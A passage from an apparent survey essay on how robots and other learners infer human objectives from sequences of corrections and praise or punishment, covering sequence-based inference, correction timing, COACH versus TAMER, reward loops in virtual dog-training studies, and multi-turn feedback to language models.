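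The two learners compare the person's pushes with different alternatives. The independent learner compares each push with the other pushes available at that moment. If she cares about the bag's shape, a gentler push would have scored better than her first one, and no push at all might have too, so the learner lowers its belief that she cares. The sequence learner compares her whole series of pushes with the best whole series. If the best series for someone who cares about the shape also has to squeeze the bag on the way, D\* includes much the same penalty as D, and the penalty cancels when the learner subtracts one from the other.

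In the numerical bag example, even with this comparison, the learner still takes the careful person for careless at α = 1, because her two pushes score −1.5 + 1 = −0.5, less than the 0 for doing nothing. Below α = 2/3, the pushes become her best plan, but they are also a careless person's best plan, so the approximate formula gives them a probability of 1 under both objectives and the learner cannot tell which one she has. With an exact denominator, the learner would correctly favor the careful objective, giving it a probability of 56% at α = 0.5, because a careful person has fewer good alternatives.

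Real pushes can take any size and direction, so an exact tie is unlikely, but a milder form of the same weakness remains. If many different sequences would serve an objective well, its true denominator is large. The approximation keeps only the largest value, so it overestimates that objective's probability.

The method also looks less far ahead than its purpose suggests, because K counts only the pushes made so far. After one push, the learner compares that push with the best single push, and a careful person limited to one push would not use it to squeeze the bag. The sequence learner therefore makes the same mistake as the independent one. It corrects the mistake when the second push arrives by scoring both pushes again as a pair, whereas the independent learner keeps the factor it assigned to the first. The far-sighted learner described earlier would not have made the mistake.

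### Finding the best sequence in advance

To use the formula, the learner needs D\* for every candidate objective, so it must search for the best sequence of K pushes for each one. The search has to choose discrete time steps for the pushes, as well as their strength and direction, which vary continuously. Gradient-based optimisers work well for continuous quantities but not for choosing time steps.

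Li and colleagues therefore split the search in two:

1. Pick K time steps at random, skipping any combination already tried.
2. Use a gradient-based optimiser to find the pushes at those times that give the highest accumulated evidence.
3. Keep the result if it beats the best one so far.
4. Repeat until the allotted number of rounds runs out.

The search requires only the robots' original plan, a candidate objective, and the settings α and γ, so it can run before the person arrives. The robots store a value of D\* for each candidate and each number of pushes. During the task, they look up the stored values and only have to calculate D for the pushes she makes, which takes little time.

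The stored values let the method learn during the task, but they also limit where it can be used. They apply only to one original plan, so a new plan needs a new search, and they cover only the candidate objectives that somebody listed beforehand. A random search can also miss the best sequence. If it finds a poor D\* for some objective, the person's pushes appear closer to the best than they are, so the learner always overestimates how likely that objective is.

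### The experiments with one and two robots

In the experiments, Li and colleagues added a third learner, which compares the final path with the original plan only after the corrections are over. It does not use the paths in between. Earlier methods of this kind can combine many corrections, but they improve only the robot's next attempt at the task.

In the first experiment, fifteen people steered simulated robots in a web browser. They could watch the robots' paths, select a robot, and correct it with the arrow keys. The robots initially headed towards the wrong goal. The objective was to reach the right goal, avoid a danger zone, keep the path short and, with two robots, stay in formation by keeping the same distance apart. Participants gave corrections over five episodes, in one scenario with a single robot and another with two.

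The sequence learner was the most accurate in both scenarios. The final-path learner did about as well with one robot, but its accuracy dropped sharply with two.

With a single robot, a person can keep correcting until its path is almost exactly what she wants, and the finished path then reveals her objective no matter how she arrived at it. With two robots and one pair of hands, she cannot get everything right, even if she makes the best corrections available to her. Some stretches of the final path keep clear of the danger zone, others keep the formation, and few do both. A learner that uses only the final path cannot detect that these flaws were unavoidable, and may treat them as preferences. The sequence learner compares what she did with the best anyone could have done under the same restriction, so it can account for these flaws.

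In the second experiment, nine people physically corrected two real robot arms carrying a full grocery bag. The arms were heading for a container on the right, and the participants had to redirect them to one on the left without squeezing or stretching the bag. Again they could correct only one arm at a time. Each person completed five episodes, and after each one the learner had to pick the right objective out of three, so guessing would succeed 33% of the time.

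| Learner | What it scores | What it compares this with | Learns during the task | Accuracy (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence | Every path, with later ones counting at least as much | The best series with the same number of pushes | Yes | 82.22% (21.99) |
| Independent | Each path separately | Other pushes available at that moment | Yes | 31.11% (26.99) |
| Final-path | The last path only | Other possible final paths | No | 53.33% (13.30) |

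Across the 45 episodes (nine people with five each), the percentages correspond to 37 correct answers for the sequence learner, 14 for the independent learner and 24 for the final-path learner. With so few participants, the averages are imprecise. If the standard deviations describe differences between participants, rough 95% intervals run from 65% to 99% for the sequence learner, from 10% to 52% for the independent learner, and from 43% to 64% for the final-path learner. The gap between the sequence and independent learners is much too large to be explained by chance. The sequence learner's advantage over the final-path learner is probably real too, but its size is uncertain.

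The independent learner's 31% is about what guessing would give, but the learner seems to have misread many of the pushes and been right about others, rather than learned almost nothing from them. Li and colleagues report that within episodes it sometimes gave the true objective a high probability at first, but that another objective overtook the true one as more corrections came in. Uninformative pushes would have left its belief roughly unchanged. This movement away from the truth as feedback accumulates is the systematic distortion seen in the invented example.

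The sequence learner, in contrast, kept ranking the true objective above the other two as corrections accumulated. Its near-sightedness after the first push evidently did little harm with these three candidates. It might do more harm if the robots acted decisively on an early belief, or if the candidates included one that differed from the true objective only in how much the bag's shape matters.

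### What the experiments leave open

Li and colleagues set the objective for the participants. They told them which features mattered most, demonstrated the desired path, and asked them to correct the robots as well as possible with as little effort as possible. The researchers had to do this because nobody can check an inferred objective without knowing the true one. But the instructions closely matched the sequence learner's model of people, which rewards good paths and penalises effort. People at home might push the robot only until the result is tolerable.

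The rule about correcting one robot at a time also made temporary damage almost unavoidable. The experiments therefore show how such damage affects a learner, but not how often it happens when people can correct a robot however they like.

Picking the correct objective from a list of three is easier than estimating weights that could take any value. But the test is strict in one respect, because a learner gets no credit for picking a nearly correct objective, even if a robot acting on it would behave well.

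It is also hard to tell which part of the method accounts for its results. The sequence learner differs from the independent one in its comparison and, unless α is 1, in how much weight it gives to earlier paths. Li and colleagues do not test these two changes separately, and they give no values for α or γ. The value of α matters because, in the bag example, it determines whether the careful person's pushes count as a good plan at all.

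The most informative condition to add to the experiments would be a learner that multiplies one probability per push but looks ahead when scoring each one. In the invented example, such a learner did as well as one that judged complete plans. Without this condition, the experiments cannot show whether the worse performance came from near-sighted scoring or from assuming conditional independence.

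### Other answers to ambiguous corrections

Some later work on corrections addresses a different weakness of the early learners, their dependence on a fixed list of features. In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Mehta and Losey use a neural network as the reward function, so that a factory worker can teach a robot to attach a chair leg without anyone having programmed a feature for the leg's angle. The learner generates slightly altered versions of what the person did and trains the network to score the original above them. It also handles full demonstrations and rankings of the robot's attempts in the same framework. In simulations and a user study, it learned tasks more accurately than existing methods, particularly when the tasks were new to the robot.

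Losey also worked on the sequence learner, but this method does not build on its central idea. It still treats each correction as better than its alternatives, which are small variations on that correction. After the first push on the grocery bag, the network would learn to prefer the path that squeezes the bag to very similar paths, including some that squeeze it a little less. The second push would provide evidence that the bag should not be squeezed, but the training would not connect the two pushes.

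Another response is to collect less ambiguous feedback. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* points out that dragging a robot's arm away from a laptop also moves it away from the table edge, lengthens its path and changes its posture, any of which could be the reason for the correction. It proposes that the robot instead repeat the same motion while the person rearranges the scene until the motion becomes acceptable. If moving only the laptop makes the motion acceptable, the laptop's position must have been the problem.

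The paper tested this with a cup standing next to the laptop, where the robot needed to avoid only the laptop. None of the models learned this from corrections to the robot's motion, and all of them learned to avoid the area around both objects. When the training data showed the laptop being moved instead, one model learned nearly the right rule. The authors produced the data themselves and left it to future work to study when people would naturally rearrange a scene.

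Edits like these separate the possible meanings of one correction, which is useful when a push changes several features at once. The learner would still need to look at sequences. Someone swapping a laptop and a vase may have to put one of them in the robot's way for a moment, and a learner that treated this as a finished edit would repeat the grocery-bag mistake.

### When people step in

Two 2026 studies from Yale University also consider what the robot was doing before the person intervened, which the sequence learner uses only indirectly. Both use the same recordings of 120 people supervising a robot arm as it put blocks into holes of matching shape and colour. Each person watched 64 attempts in about an hour and could take hold of the arm at any point. The researchers told participants that the robot was learning from them and that their bonus depended on its success. In fact, the robot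 followed planned paths, some of which ended slightly off target or at the wrong hole, and everyone received the full bonus.

*Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* first tests whether the robot's motion can predict when people will intervene. A model using seven measures, such as how directly the arm was heading for the hole and how abruptly it changed direction, predicted interventions better than one based only on the efficiency of the path. The authors conclude that people respond to how the motion has developed as well as to where the arm is at that moment.

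They then use the timing to infer where the person wants the block to go. One learner uses only where she grasps the arm and how she first moves it, another uses only when she steps in, and a combined learner uses both. For interventions in the first 90% of the robot's path, the combined learner estimated the target more accurately than either of the others. When the data also included interventions in the last 10%, which were very common, the combined learner did worse than the one that ignored timing. People who step in that late usually grasp the arm close to the target, so the arm's position already shows where the target is.

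Timing did not help at all once the correction was over, because participants tended to let go of the arm very near the hole, and the release point alone showed almost completely what they wanted. Timing does let a robot guess the destination at the start of a correction and begin to assist sooner. The authors suggest that timing could still improve the final estimate in tasks where the end of a correction reveals less.

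This study deliberately leaves out links between corrections. Participants could intervene several times in one attempt, but the analysis uses only the first intervention in each, to keep the problem manageable. The combined learner also assumes that, given the goal and the robot's path, the moment of intervention is independent of how the person grasps the arm. The authors checked this against their data and found that the correlation between timing and grasp position was below 0.1 in both horizontal directions but −0.60 vertically. They consider this acceptable because the holes lie on a flat board. Few papers on corrections test such an assumption, and the vertical correlation shows that it can fail noticeably even within one correction.

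In a later study, Wang and Fitzgerald turned each of the 876 corrections that fell within the first 90% of the robot's path into many small comparisons. They then trained a value function, a formula that scores the situation at each moment, to match them. Some comparisons come from after the intervention, where the corrected motion should score higher than the motion it replaced. The others come from before it, and for these Wang and Fitzgerald tried two hypotheses. The first is that the value of the robot's behaviour falls steadily until the person steps in, and the second is that it rises to a peak and then drops.

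The most useful single source for inferring the goal was a moment-by-moment comparison of the corrected motion with the robot's planned motion. In the tests used to select the models, using this comparison alone gave a Kullback–Leibler divergence from the target distribution of 0.073, where 0 would be perfect. Comparing the two motions only as wholes gave 0.703. The steady decline before the intervention gave 0.159, and the peak followed by a drop gave 0.239. The steady decline best predicted when the person would step in, with an average error of about 0.9 seconds, compared with 1.1 to 1.2 seconds for the others.

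A learner that combined the moment-by-moment comparison with the steady decline did well at both tasks, but it was not significantly better at either than the stronger of its two components. It worked about as well for people whose corrections it had never seen. Shuffling the values leading up to an intervention made five of the six models tested worse at predicting its timing, so the order of the values carries information.

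All of this context comes from a single intervention. If a person's first push squeezed the grocery bag, the comparison after that intervention would rank the squeezed bag above the original plan, as a near-sighted learner does.

The comparison *before* an intervention might partly compensate for this. By the time she reaches for the second arm, the robots have been carrying a squeezed bag for a while. A learner that assumes things were getting worse until she stepped in would correctly infer from this that squeezing is bad, though it would attribute to the robots damage that she caused. Neither Yale study tests this, but the example suggests that timing could supply some of the information a near-sighted learner loses, without any model of plans.

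The existing recordings may contain some suitable cases, since participants could intervene more than once. They are unlikely to contain many in which the first correction temporarily made things worse, because guiding a single arm to a hole seldom requires this and people mostly finished in one movement.

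## Praise and punishment as a teaching strategy

Researchers call praise and punishment *evaluative feedback*. The learner acts, and a teacher responds with a treat, a scolding or a number on a scale. A push moves a robot arm however the robot interprets it, but the effect of praise depends entirely on what the learner takes it to mean.

Praise and punishment can depend on a teaching plan in two ways. A teacher may judge each action against what the learner usually does, and so praise an action early in training but punish the same action later. She may also use praise to signal that a step was right, while the learner treats it as a reward to collect as often as possible.

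### Praise for a mediocre step

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested whether people judge an action by itself or against earlier behaviour. They asked online participants to train a virtual dog to walk to a yellow tile as fast as possible without crossing any green ones. After every step, participants set a slider between −50 and 50, with marks for a mild electric shock, a scolding, doing nothing, praise and treats.

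The researchers had programmed all the dog's moves in advance. In the third and last round, the dog took the same mediocre route for every group, avoiding the green tiles but walking farther than necessary. In the first two rounds, one group saw the dog walk straight through the green tiles, another saw the mediocre route, and another saw the shortest correct route. The feedback on the first step of the last round was as follows:

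| Behaviour in the first two rounds | Mean feedback | Median | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 | 22.2 |
| Mediocre | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 | 20.7 |

People tended to praise the step if the dog had been bad and to punish it otherwise. The group that had seen a bad dog differed clearly from each of the other two groups, which did not differ clearly from each other. Individuals disagreed a good deal, as the large standard deviations show, and some punished even the improved dog.

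Earlier studies had found that trainers give less feedback as training goes on, but MacGlashan and colleagues point out that tired trainers would do the same. Tiredness can't explain why one group praised a step that another group punished, since everyone in both groups had watched two rounds.

### Feedback measured from a moving baseline

MacGlashan and colleagues propose that feedback like this resembles the *advantage*, which is how much better an action is than what the learner's present policy would achieve on average:

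A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

Here Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in situation s and then carrying on as usual. V(s) is the average Q-value of the actions available in s, weighted by how often the learner picks each one.

Suppose a learner can choose between three actions worth 10, 6 and 0. A teacher whose feedback equals the advantage would respond like this:

| What the learner does now | Average value | Feedback for the best action | For the middle action | For the worst action |
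|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the worst action | 0 | +10 | +6 | 0 |
| Always the middle action | 6 | +4 | 0 | −6 |
| Always the best action | 10 | 0 | −4 | −10 |

The middle action earns +6 from a learner's worst starting point and −4 once the learner has mastered the task, although the teacher considers the action worth 6 throughout. MacGlashan and colleagues call this strategy *policy shaping*, in which the teacher rewards an imperfect action while it is an improvement and punishes it once the learner can do better. Under the same formula, praise for the best action shrinks from +10 to 0 as the learner adopts it, and larger improvements earn more praise. According to MacGlashan and colleagues, behaviour analysts, who study how rewards and punishments change behaviour, teach trainers to use all three strategies.

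The advantage only partly fits the experiment's results. It correctly predicts that people praise a mediocre route if the dog had been doing worse and punish it if the dog had been doing better. But a dog that repeats its usual mediocre route has an advantage of zero, and participants gave it the harshest feedback. They may have expected it to improve, or lost patience with a dog that ignored them. The results are therefore better evidence that feedback depends on how the learner had been behaving than that it follows this formula.

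Praise for the middle action is not instrumentally bad feedback, because a learner that stopped there would still have improved from 0 to 6. But the praise can mislead the learner. Suppose a learner that always takes the worst action tries the middle one, receives +6 and adopts it. It then tries the best action and receives +4. If it treats both numbers as ratings on a fixed scale, it will conclude that the middle action is better and go back to it. The feedback was accurate, but it measured improvement over the learner's current action, so the best action is worth 6 + 4 = 10.

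The second piece of feedback depends on the first, because the teacher reacts to what the learner has already learned. The learner can account for this fairly easily, since it knows its own policy at each moment.

This works only if the teacher correctly understands the learner's policy, which she has to guess from its behaviour. MacGlashan and colleagues suggest studying how the policy people imagine differs from the real one. The question still matters for interface design. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) points out that research has paid more attention to how machines learn from feedback than to how users can tell whether their feedback improved a policy.

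### How COACH and TAMER use praise

MacGlashan and colleagues built a learning algorithm on this idea and called it COACH, for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans. In an actor-critic algorithm, the actor is the policy, and the critic is a separate component that estimates whether each action turned out better or worse than expected. COACH has no such component and uses the person's feedback instead. After each action, it updates the numbers that define the policy:

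change = α × feedback × (gradient of the action's probability ÷ the action's probability),

where α is a small step size. The gradient is the direction in which those numbers have to move to make the action more likely. Praise moves them that way, punishment moves them the opposite way, and silence leaves them where they are. Dividing by the probability compensates for the fact that the learner takes some actions more often than others and so gets more feedback on them.

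If the feedback equals the advantage on average, the policy converges to a local optimum, which no small change can improve. Adding the same amount to the feedback for every action in a given situation does not affect this guarantee. In the example with three actions, the +6 makes the middle action more likely, the later +4 makes the best one more likely, and a −4 discourages going back. COACH never has to compare the +4 with the +6. It also learns only what to do and never estimates the objective, so it avoids getting the objective wrong.

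A robot may choose an action every 33 milliseconds, while a person takes 0.2 to 0.8 seconds to respond, so feedback arrives several actions late. The robot version of COACH therefore applies feedback to the action six decisions earlier and, with less weight, to the ones before it. For an ordinary reward or punishment, the weight halves for about every 0.45 seconds further back. For strong rewards, which have a separate button, it halves only every four minutes or just under, so one press can reinforce a long series of actions.

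TAMER, an older algorithm that Knox and Stone introduced in 2009, makes the opposite assumption. It learns a function Ĥ that predicts the teacher's feedback H for each action in each situation, by making

the sum of [Ĥ(s, a) − H(s, a)]²

as small as possible over all the feedback so far. It then takes whichever action has the highest predicted feedback. As Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021) explain in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, TAMER assumes that feedback depends only on how good the action is and not on what the learner usually does.

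This assumption causes trouble when praise tapers off. MacGlashan and colleagues demonstrated the problem on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. They wanted it to stay still whenever it saw a pink ball and to drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. They first taught it to stay with many rapid rewards, which added up to a strong signal, and then taught it to drive towards the cylinder. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed still, but after they rewarded it once for this, it drove forward.

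Suppose TAMER has learned to predict a reward of 5 for staying and 4 for driving forward. If the teacher then gives a reward of 1 for staying, the prediction for staying falls. Once it drops below 4, the robot drives forward instead, so the teacher's mild approval has worked as a punishment. With COACH, any reward for staying makes staying more likely.

The researchers also trained the robot in five behaviours. COACH learned them all, each in less than two minutes. TAMER learned the three simpler ones, such as following the ball, but failed at the two that the trainer taught in parts. One of these was driving back and forth between the ball and the cylinder. By the time TAMER had learned the cylinder part, it had forgotten some of the ball part.

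The other was a form of lure training. The trainer taught the robot to follow the ball, used the ball to lead it to the cylinder, and then gave one strong reward for the whole sequence. Afterwards, COACH could find the cylinder without the ball. TAMER failed here because it cannot apply one reward to a long series of actions, which has little to do with tapering.

The comparison favoured COACH. The only trainer was one of COACH's designers, who deliberately gave less praise as the robot improved. A trainer who kept each action's rating steady might have suited TAMER better. Zhang and colleagues report that in MacGlashan and colleagues' simulations, a learner's success depended critically on whether the feedback matched its assumptions.

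Human trainers differ in their feedback strategies as well as their baselines. Zhang and colleagues describe studies in which some trainers mostly rewarded correct actions, others mostly punished mistakes, and some gave hardly any feedback. In one study, researchers changed what trainers meant by silence by telling them that the learner would take it as approval or as disapproval.

### How a dog can profit from never reaching the house

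Even a teacher who never changes her standards can mislead a learner that adds up her praise. Suppose she wants a dog to walk from a start tile to a middle tile and then into a house on the third tile, where the exercise ends. She gives +1 for a step forward, −0.5 for a step back and +1 for entering the house. The dog's discount factor is 0.9, so a reward loses a tenth of its value for each step the dog waits.

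Going straight to the house is worth

1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9.

Walking back and forth between the first two tiles for ever is worth

1 − 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.9² × 1 − 0.9³ × 0.5 + … = (1 − 0.45) / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 2.89.

A dog that maximises reward will therefore never go in. Researchers call such a loop a *positive reward cycle*, in which the learner returns to where it started and has gained more reward than it lost. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) prove that a fixed pattern of feedback cannot teach a reward-maximising learner the behaviour the teacher wants if the feedback contains such a loop and the loop yields more reward than that behaviour.

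The teacher's responses are all correct if they are read as signs of whether an action is right or wrong. Stepping forward is right, stepping back is wrong, and entering the house is right. A dog that interpreted the responses this way would go straight into the house.

In *Social is special*, Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) argue that feedback works best when learners treat it as information about an action's value, including where the action leads, rather than as a reward in itself. If so, the +1 for a step forward already reflects the value of reaching the house ahead, and a dog that adds up its rewards while walking in circles counts that value again on every lap. Comparisons between clips can cause a related confusion between advantage and reward.

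*Social is special* also uses this idea to explain how a teacher can withdraw praise without undoing her work. In one example, a mother encourages a toddler who is struggling to open a box and then has to leave the room. The child keeps trying and succeeds. A child working only for smiles would have had no reason to continue.

The teacher could still train the reward-maximising dog by adjusting her rewards and penalties. With the other numbers unchanged, the loop stops being worthwhile if the penalty for a step back is more than 0.71, or if the reward for entering the house is more than about 2.1. She could also reward only entering the house, but the dog would get no guidance on the way. The original rewards and penalties would teach the dog correctly if it didn't look as far ahead, with a discount factor below about 0.82.

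When engineers add rewards to speed up learning, a general method for avoiding these loops is to give every situation a score and reward the learner for the discounted change in that score. The learner then loses by going back what it gained by going forward. In this example, a step back would bring a penalty of 1.11, and a full lap would earn 1 − 0.9 × 1.11, or zero. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, explains that the method's classical guarantee requires fixed scores, whereas guidance in current systems often changes as the learner improves. A teacher who gradually withdraws her praise is an everyday example of such changing guidance.

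### Do people create these loops?

Ho and colleagues used positive reward cycles, in which a learner can keep gaining reward by repeating a loop of actions, to find out what people mean by rewards. People who think of rewards as something for the learner to accumulate should avoid creating such loops, or remove any that a learner discovers, while people who think of them as signals have no reason to worry about loops.

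The experiments took place in a virtual garden laid out as a three-by-three grid of tiles. A path ran from the bottom left corner up the left side and along the top to a house in the top right corner, and flower beds covered the other four. Participants had to teach a dog to follow the path into the house. They could give four kinds of feedback, which were a shock (−1), a scolding (−0.5), praise (0.5) and treats (1).

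In the first experiment, 39 people each watched 24 different dogs take one step each, which together covered every possible move. Of these people, 36 gave feedback that contained at least one profitable loop. The researchers counted a short loop along the path only if both of its steps earned a reward. For longer loops through the flower beds, they relied on each participant's view of which mixtures of scolding and praise a dog would prefer to nothing. One six-step loop, up the path and back down to the start through the flower beds, earned an average of +1.20 per lap.

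About 15 participants rewarded correct steps and punished wrong ones, as the sign theory predicts. Another 16 rewarded any step onto the path, even one leading away from the house, which the researchers had not expected. Ho and colleagues suggest that these people may have wanted to teach the dog to stay on the path before teaching it where to go. That would be a plan in stages, but each dog appeared only once, so participants had no chance to carry out the later stage. They may simply have thought of the path as allowed and the flower beds as forbidden.

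People might use treats as payments and spoken praise as a signal, which would make a scale that combined the two hard to interpret. So the researchers ran the experiment again with 80 new participants. Half could give only physical feedback, such as a shock, a rub or a biscuit, and half could give only spoken praise and scolding. Profitable loops appeared in the feedback of 36 of the 40 people in the physical group and 35 of the 40 in the spoken group.

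Feedback on isolated steps leaves out the history that matters so much in MacGlashan and colleagues' experiment. In the next study, 37 people trained one dog over eight game days. The dog was scripted to improve for five days, perform perfectly for two, and walk the six-step loop on the last. By then the loop received less reward than in the first experiment, but still +0.67 on average. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (2015), by Ho, Littman and colleagues, had already reported the data from this study and the one with isolated steps, so the two papers do not independently confirm the result. The 2015 paper reports that feedback on the loop was net positive for 24 of the 37 participants.

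In a longer version with 41 people, the dog behaved perfectly for seven days before it walked the loop. Feedback for the loop then averaged +0.19, which is not clearly different from zero. Praise for correct steps along the path had also been falling by about 0.05 a day, though it was still 0.43 on the day of the loop. Ho and colleagues note that other loops may still have earned the dog net praise, and that teachers who wanted to eliminate the loop could easily have made its total feedback negative.

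These declining rewards fit neither simple theory. If praise only signalled that a step was correct, it should have stayed the same, because the step was as correct on day twelve as on day five. If it equalled the advantage, it should have dropped to about zero during the perfect days. People seem to have done something in between, and the earlier paper suggests that some were trying to wean the dog off rewards.

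Participants in the eight-day study also rated the dog's ability and its improvement after each day. Their ability ratings closely matched its actual performance, with an average correlation of 0.95, but their improvement ratings correlated with the actual changes at only 0.44. A teacher who rewards improvement therefore relies on the less accurate of these two judgements.

### When the learner exploits its teacher

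The scripted dogs could not take advantage of the people training them. In their last set of experiments, Ho and colleagues had 540 people train learners that responded to the feedback. Participants had ten game days of at most ten steps each, and the researchers told them that their bonus depended on how well the learner did afterwards.

Four of the six types of learner maximised reward. Two of these learned by trial and error, and two could plan ahead using a map of the garden. Within each pair, one started out expecting high reward from unfamiliar moves and the other expected none. The remaining two types used Bayes' rule to infer from the feedback which behaviour the teacher wanted. They differed only in which behaviours they considered likely at the start.

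The experiment had three versions, with 180 participants each. In one, the dogs sometimes explored at random. In another, they always did what they currently thought best. The third replaced the dogs with a muddy four-year-old called Alex, who had to reach the bathroom along a wooden floor without stepping on a white carpet.

The results were similar in all three. People taught every type of learner to stay mostly on the path, but they taught the whole task far more successfully to learners that interpreted feedback as a sign. The reward-maximising learners tended to walk around collecting praise instead of going in. Those that could plan were generally the hardest to teach, because they were better at finding loops that gave a net reward.

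The task was not too difficult for these learners. Simulated teachers trained all six types by giving a large reward for reaching the house and punishing steps backwards or into the flower beds.

The human teachers did not adapt to learners that exploited their praise. Praise for the correct steps before the last one started at roughly 0.6 to 0.7 and fell by only 0.01 to 0.03 a day, no faster for those learners than for others. In the first version, learners that could plan received slightly more praise than those that learned by trial and error. In the second, reward-maximising learners received slightly more than the others for steps near the house.

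Ho and colleagues conclude that people strongly tend to use rewards and punishments as communication. The participants' failure to adapt supports this, but it could have another cause. Nobody told them how the learner worked, and someone watching a dog pace up and down the path might not realise that her praise was responsible. They had at most a hundred steps, which may not have been enough to discover this and try something else.

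### Do teachers assume a near-sighted learner?

People might also create loops that yield net reward because they assume that the learner doesn't look ahead. A dog that cares only about its next treat would never walk back to earn two more later, so its teacher could reward each correct step without creating a problem. *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners* (Chuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) tested this idea. Two of the researchers had also worked on the 2019 experiments.

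The garden was a row of four tiles with a door at the right-hand end. The dog started on the tile next to the door and returned to that tile whenever it went through the door. Participants had to teach it to walk towards the door from every tile. The dog could learn what to do on the far tiles only by going there, so the teacher first had to draw it away from the door by punishing steps towards the door or rewarding steps away from it. Once the dog reached the far end, the teacher could start rewarding steps towards the door or punishing steps away from it.

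The opening feedback in this task is instrumentally bad in the strict sense, because if training stopped there, the dog would walk away from the door, while an untrained dog would have no preference. Yet the fastest teaching strategy, which the researchers found by computer, begins with this feedback. It takes 11 steps on average and uses as little misleading feedback as possible, since the teacher will have to undo all of it.

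Chuang and colleagues proved that an ideal teacher could train all the types of learner in their study equally fast, so if people found one type easier, it was presumably closer to what they expected of a learner. The analysis covered 749 people, who each trained up to three dogs, with at most 40 steps per dog. Everyone could see the dog's current preferences on the screen. Some could also see how the feedback they were about to give would change those preferences, but this made little difference to how often they succeeded.

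| Type of learner | Dogs trained successfully |
|---|---|
| Reward-maximising, discount factor 0 | 47–51% |
| Reward-maximising, discount factor 0.1 | 47% |
| Reward-maximising, discount factor 0.45 | 35–37% |
| Reward-maximising, discount factor 0.9 | 22–25% |
| Treats feedback as a sign | 26–33% |

People did best with learners that ignored future rewards (a discount factor of 0). Chuang and colleagues suggest that teachers assume they can predict and steer the learner from one moment to the next. That would explain, without appealing to communication, the loops that yield net reward, because a learner that ignores future rewards would not exploit them.

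The two explanations overlap. Chuang and colleagues show that one of their sign-reading learners is mathematically equivalent to a reward-maximising learner with a discount factor of 0 that averages all the feedback it has received for an action. Under either interpretation, the learner doesn't seek future praise, so the loops in the 2019 experiments can't show which one people had in mind.

Some evidence from those experiments suggests that people don't think dogs live entirely in the moment. Of the 39 participants in the first experiment, 35 thought a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four rounds of praise to nothing. But someone can believe a dog would enjoy the whole sequence without believing it would seek out the scoldings to get the praise.

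The low success rate of the sign-reading learners, which had done well in the nine-tile garden, probably comes from how they combine feedback. Suppose the teacher punishes a step towards the door with −1 to send the dog away, and later rewards the same step with +1. One sign-reading learner adds up its feedback and the other averages it, so both end up at 0 and learn nothing about that step. The reward-maximising learner with a discount factor of 0 gives 90% of the weight to the latest feedback, so a single reward changes its value for the step from −0.9 to 0.1 × (−0.9) + 0.9 × 1 = 0.81.

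A learner that adds up feedback this way in effect assumes that the pieces are conditionally independent, and multiplies the probability it gives an action by one factor for each piece. The sign-reading learners in the nine-tile garden also multiplied one factor per piece, given the behaviour they thought the teacher wanted. This did no harm there, because praise for each correct step was accurate on its own. In the row of four tiles, the early feedback is false about the final goal, so a learner that keeps all of it as evidence needs more teaching to correct what it inferred.

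Giving most of the weight to recent feedback is only a crude solution, since it would also let one careless response erase a correct lesson. The study doesn't separate the effect of this weighting from that of the discount factor, because all four reward-maximising learners used the same weighting.

The order of the feedback mattered. For each participant, Chuang and colleagues simulated 1,000 learners and shuffled the order of the feedback the person had given for each action on each tile. None of these learners learned the right behaviour. Real participants succeeded with about half the dogs at best, and usually needed more than 20 steps where an ideal teacher needed 11. Many people can evidently give feedback that is wrong when they give it and correct it later, though inefficiently. As with the grocery bag, participants had little choice in this task, so their success does not show how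 often they would teach this way if they could teach the behaviour directly.

### From virtual gardens to other learners

The participants in all these experiments knew exactly what they were supposed to teach, so the experiments don't cover people who figure out what they want while teaching. Giving a virtual shock also has no consequences for the teacher, whereas a dog owner would probably hesitate to give a real one just to send the dog to the other end of the garden.

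On a small grid with nine tiles and one correct route, a teacher can also notice almost every change in the dog's policy, which may be why participants judged its ability so accurately. The TurtleBot trials used a real robot with noisy camera images, but the only trainer was an expert on the method.

Some recent work assumes, without retesting, that feedback depends on the learner's policy. *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025), a survey of how robots learn hand skills from people, states that this assumption more accurately reflects how human feedback changes during learning.

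Results from more complex tasks are harder to interpret. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) examined live feedback from 50 people on three tasks, including bowling and hide-and-seek. Participants often gave very different scores to nearly identical behaviour at different moments, which the paper takes as strong evidence that human feedback is inconsistent. Inconsistency and delayed reactions may each explain some of the variation, but teachers who compare behaviour with what came before would also give the same behaviour different scores, as they did with the virtual dog. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know what each person thought the learner could already do.

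## Criticism of a language model's answers over several turns

A person correcting a chatbot can explain her plan in words, which she can't do by pushing a robot arm. Feedback that makes sense only as part of a multi-step plan should therefore be easier to recognise in a conversation. But many methods that learn from conversations first split them into single exchanges, which separates a request from the one that explains it.

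### A request to put everything in, then cut it

In an invented example, a user needs a one-page briefing on a new bus route. The model's first draft fills half a page and covers four of the ten points that matter. The user writes "put everything in, never mind the length" and gets all ten points on five pages. Then she writes "now cut it to a page" and gets eight points on one page.

Suppose she values a draft at one point per item covered, minus three points per page. The three drafts score 2.5, −5 and 5. If she had asked for one page straight away, the model would have chosen six items, for a score of 3. Her first request is instrumentally bad feedback because it makes the draft worse but starts the best sequence of requests available to her.

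A system that stores each turn separately might record two comparisons, with the second draft better than the first and the third better than the second. If p is the unknown penalty per page, these comparisons imply

10 − 5p > 4 − 0.5p, so p < 1.33

8 − p > 10 − 5p, so p > 0.5.

The two labels don't contradict each other, so the learner has no evidence that one is wrong. It infers a penalty p between 0.5 and 1.33, but the true value is 3. With p = 1, it would later give her ten items on two pages, although she would prefer six on half a page.

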